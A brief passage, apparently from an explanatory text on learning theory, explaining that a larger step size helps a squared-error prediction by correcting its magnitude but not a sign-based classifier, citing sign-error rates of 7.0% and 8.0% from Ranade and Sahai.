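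The advantage also depends on using squared error as the measure. By a formula that Ranade and Sahai quote from earlier work, the exact fit predicts the wrong sign for 7.0% of Gaussian test inputs, and one pass at the larger rate does so for 8.0%. The exact fit has learned the signal in nearly the right proportion to the nuisance, but its predictions are too small. A large rate corrects their size, which improves a numerical prediction but does not help a classifier that uses only the sign.
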